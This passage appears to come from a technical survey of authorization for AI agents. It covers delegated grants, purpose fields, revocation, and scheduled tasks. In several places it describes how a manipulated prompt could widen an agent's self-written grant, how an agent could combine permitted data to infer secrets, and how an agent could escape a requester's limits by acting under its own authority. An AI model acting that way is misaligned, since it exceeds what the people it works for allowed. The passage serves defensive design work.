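Templates suit tasks a company can predict, but people in Slack ask for almost anything. A model could write a grant for each request, but Surapani and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the model would be setting its own limits and a manipulated prompt could widen them. The user could review the grant first, but would need to understand it and notice any unnecessary permissions. AAuth Mission's separate approval has the same problem if the approver sees only a broad description.

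Even an accurate grant is usually broader than the request. Surapani and colleagues give another example, in which a user wants the cheapest flight to Tokyo, which costs $847, and the grant allows up to $1,500. This grant has the same problem as the $500 limit that Sharma and colleagues criticised, because it would also permit a $1,400 booking. PAuth could in principle require the exact fare, though it would need a trustworthy record of the search results.

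DelegateGuard's purpose field does little to close this gap. Purposes are short strings arranged like folders, and the monitor checks only that the stated purpose falls under the granted one, not whether an action serves that purpose. In the tests, agents gained nothing by stating a misleading purpose, because the limits on data and destinations still applied. Those limits seem to provide most of the protection, while the purpose helps people understand and audit the grant.

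An agent can also do harm by combining permitted actions. It might read calendars, messages and customer records that its task requires, and infer a confidential deal that is not mentioned in any of them. Surapani and colleagues found no existing mechanism that limits what an agent may learn in total during a task.

The first grant must also respect the requester's rights. If the adapter gives an employee's task access to the salary table only because the employee asked for it, every later check will pass. Gallo's model rules this out by requiring *C*₀ to be part of what the requester may cause, but a company must still look up and apply those rights when it creates the grant.

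### Work that outlasts the request

A grant can become wrong while an agent is still using it, for example if the user cancels the task, changes the instructions or loses access to the data. Expiry times are a poor substitute for tracking these changes, because a token may remain valid long after the task has finished or expire halfway through it. DelegateGuard's prototype has no expiry times, though developers could add them, according to the paper.

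Revocation handles a cancelled task well if every action passes through one monitor. An agent may still have queued work when the user cancels, and DelegateGuard will refuse that work when the agent tries to run it. With ordinary token exchange, the agent's derived token might still work after the cancellation. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that services subscribe to notices of events such as a disabled account, and stop using affected tokens without undue delay. Once a delegation chain crosses into another company, the first company depends on that company to act on the notice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns more generally that failures between companies' agents can fall outside any single company's controls.

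Revocation also cannot recall an email or undo a completed payment. Gallo leaves open whether revocation should block only new steps or also cancel authority that earlier steps have already passed on. Cancelling everything is safer when a credential has leaked, but it could stop a job partway and leave things worse than if the job had stopped earlier or finished.

Scheduled work raises a harder problem because nobody may be there to cancel it. Suppose Ana asks for a weekly report on supplier payments, then moves to another department. If the agent keeps using her old grant, it has access she no longer has. If the grant ends when she moves, her former colleagues lose a report they may still need. A new owner could approve a fresh grant, but someone at the company has to notice that the task needs one.

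The company could instead let the agent continue under its own accounts, as Claude Tag does for scheduled tasks. The report would then continue after Ana's move, but her rights would no longer limit what the agent can read for it. Gallo acknowledges a related gap in Proof-of-Continuity, which does not determine when an agent may start a new chain under its own authority. A manipulated agent could escape the limits on someone else's request by treating the resulting action as its own work.

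Asking the requester to approve sensitive steps is also difficult in long tasks. Kasselman and colleagues say that a click in the agent's own interface does not count as authorization unless the authorization server issues a matching grant. They add that standards may need further work to support confirmation partway through a task. If Ana has gone home when the agent needs her approval, the agent has to wait unless the original grant names someone else who may decide.
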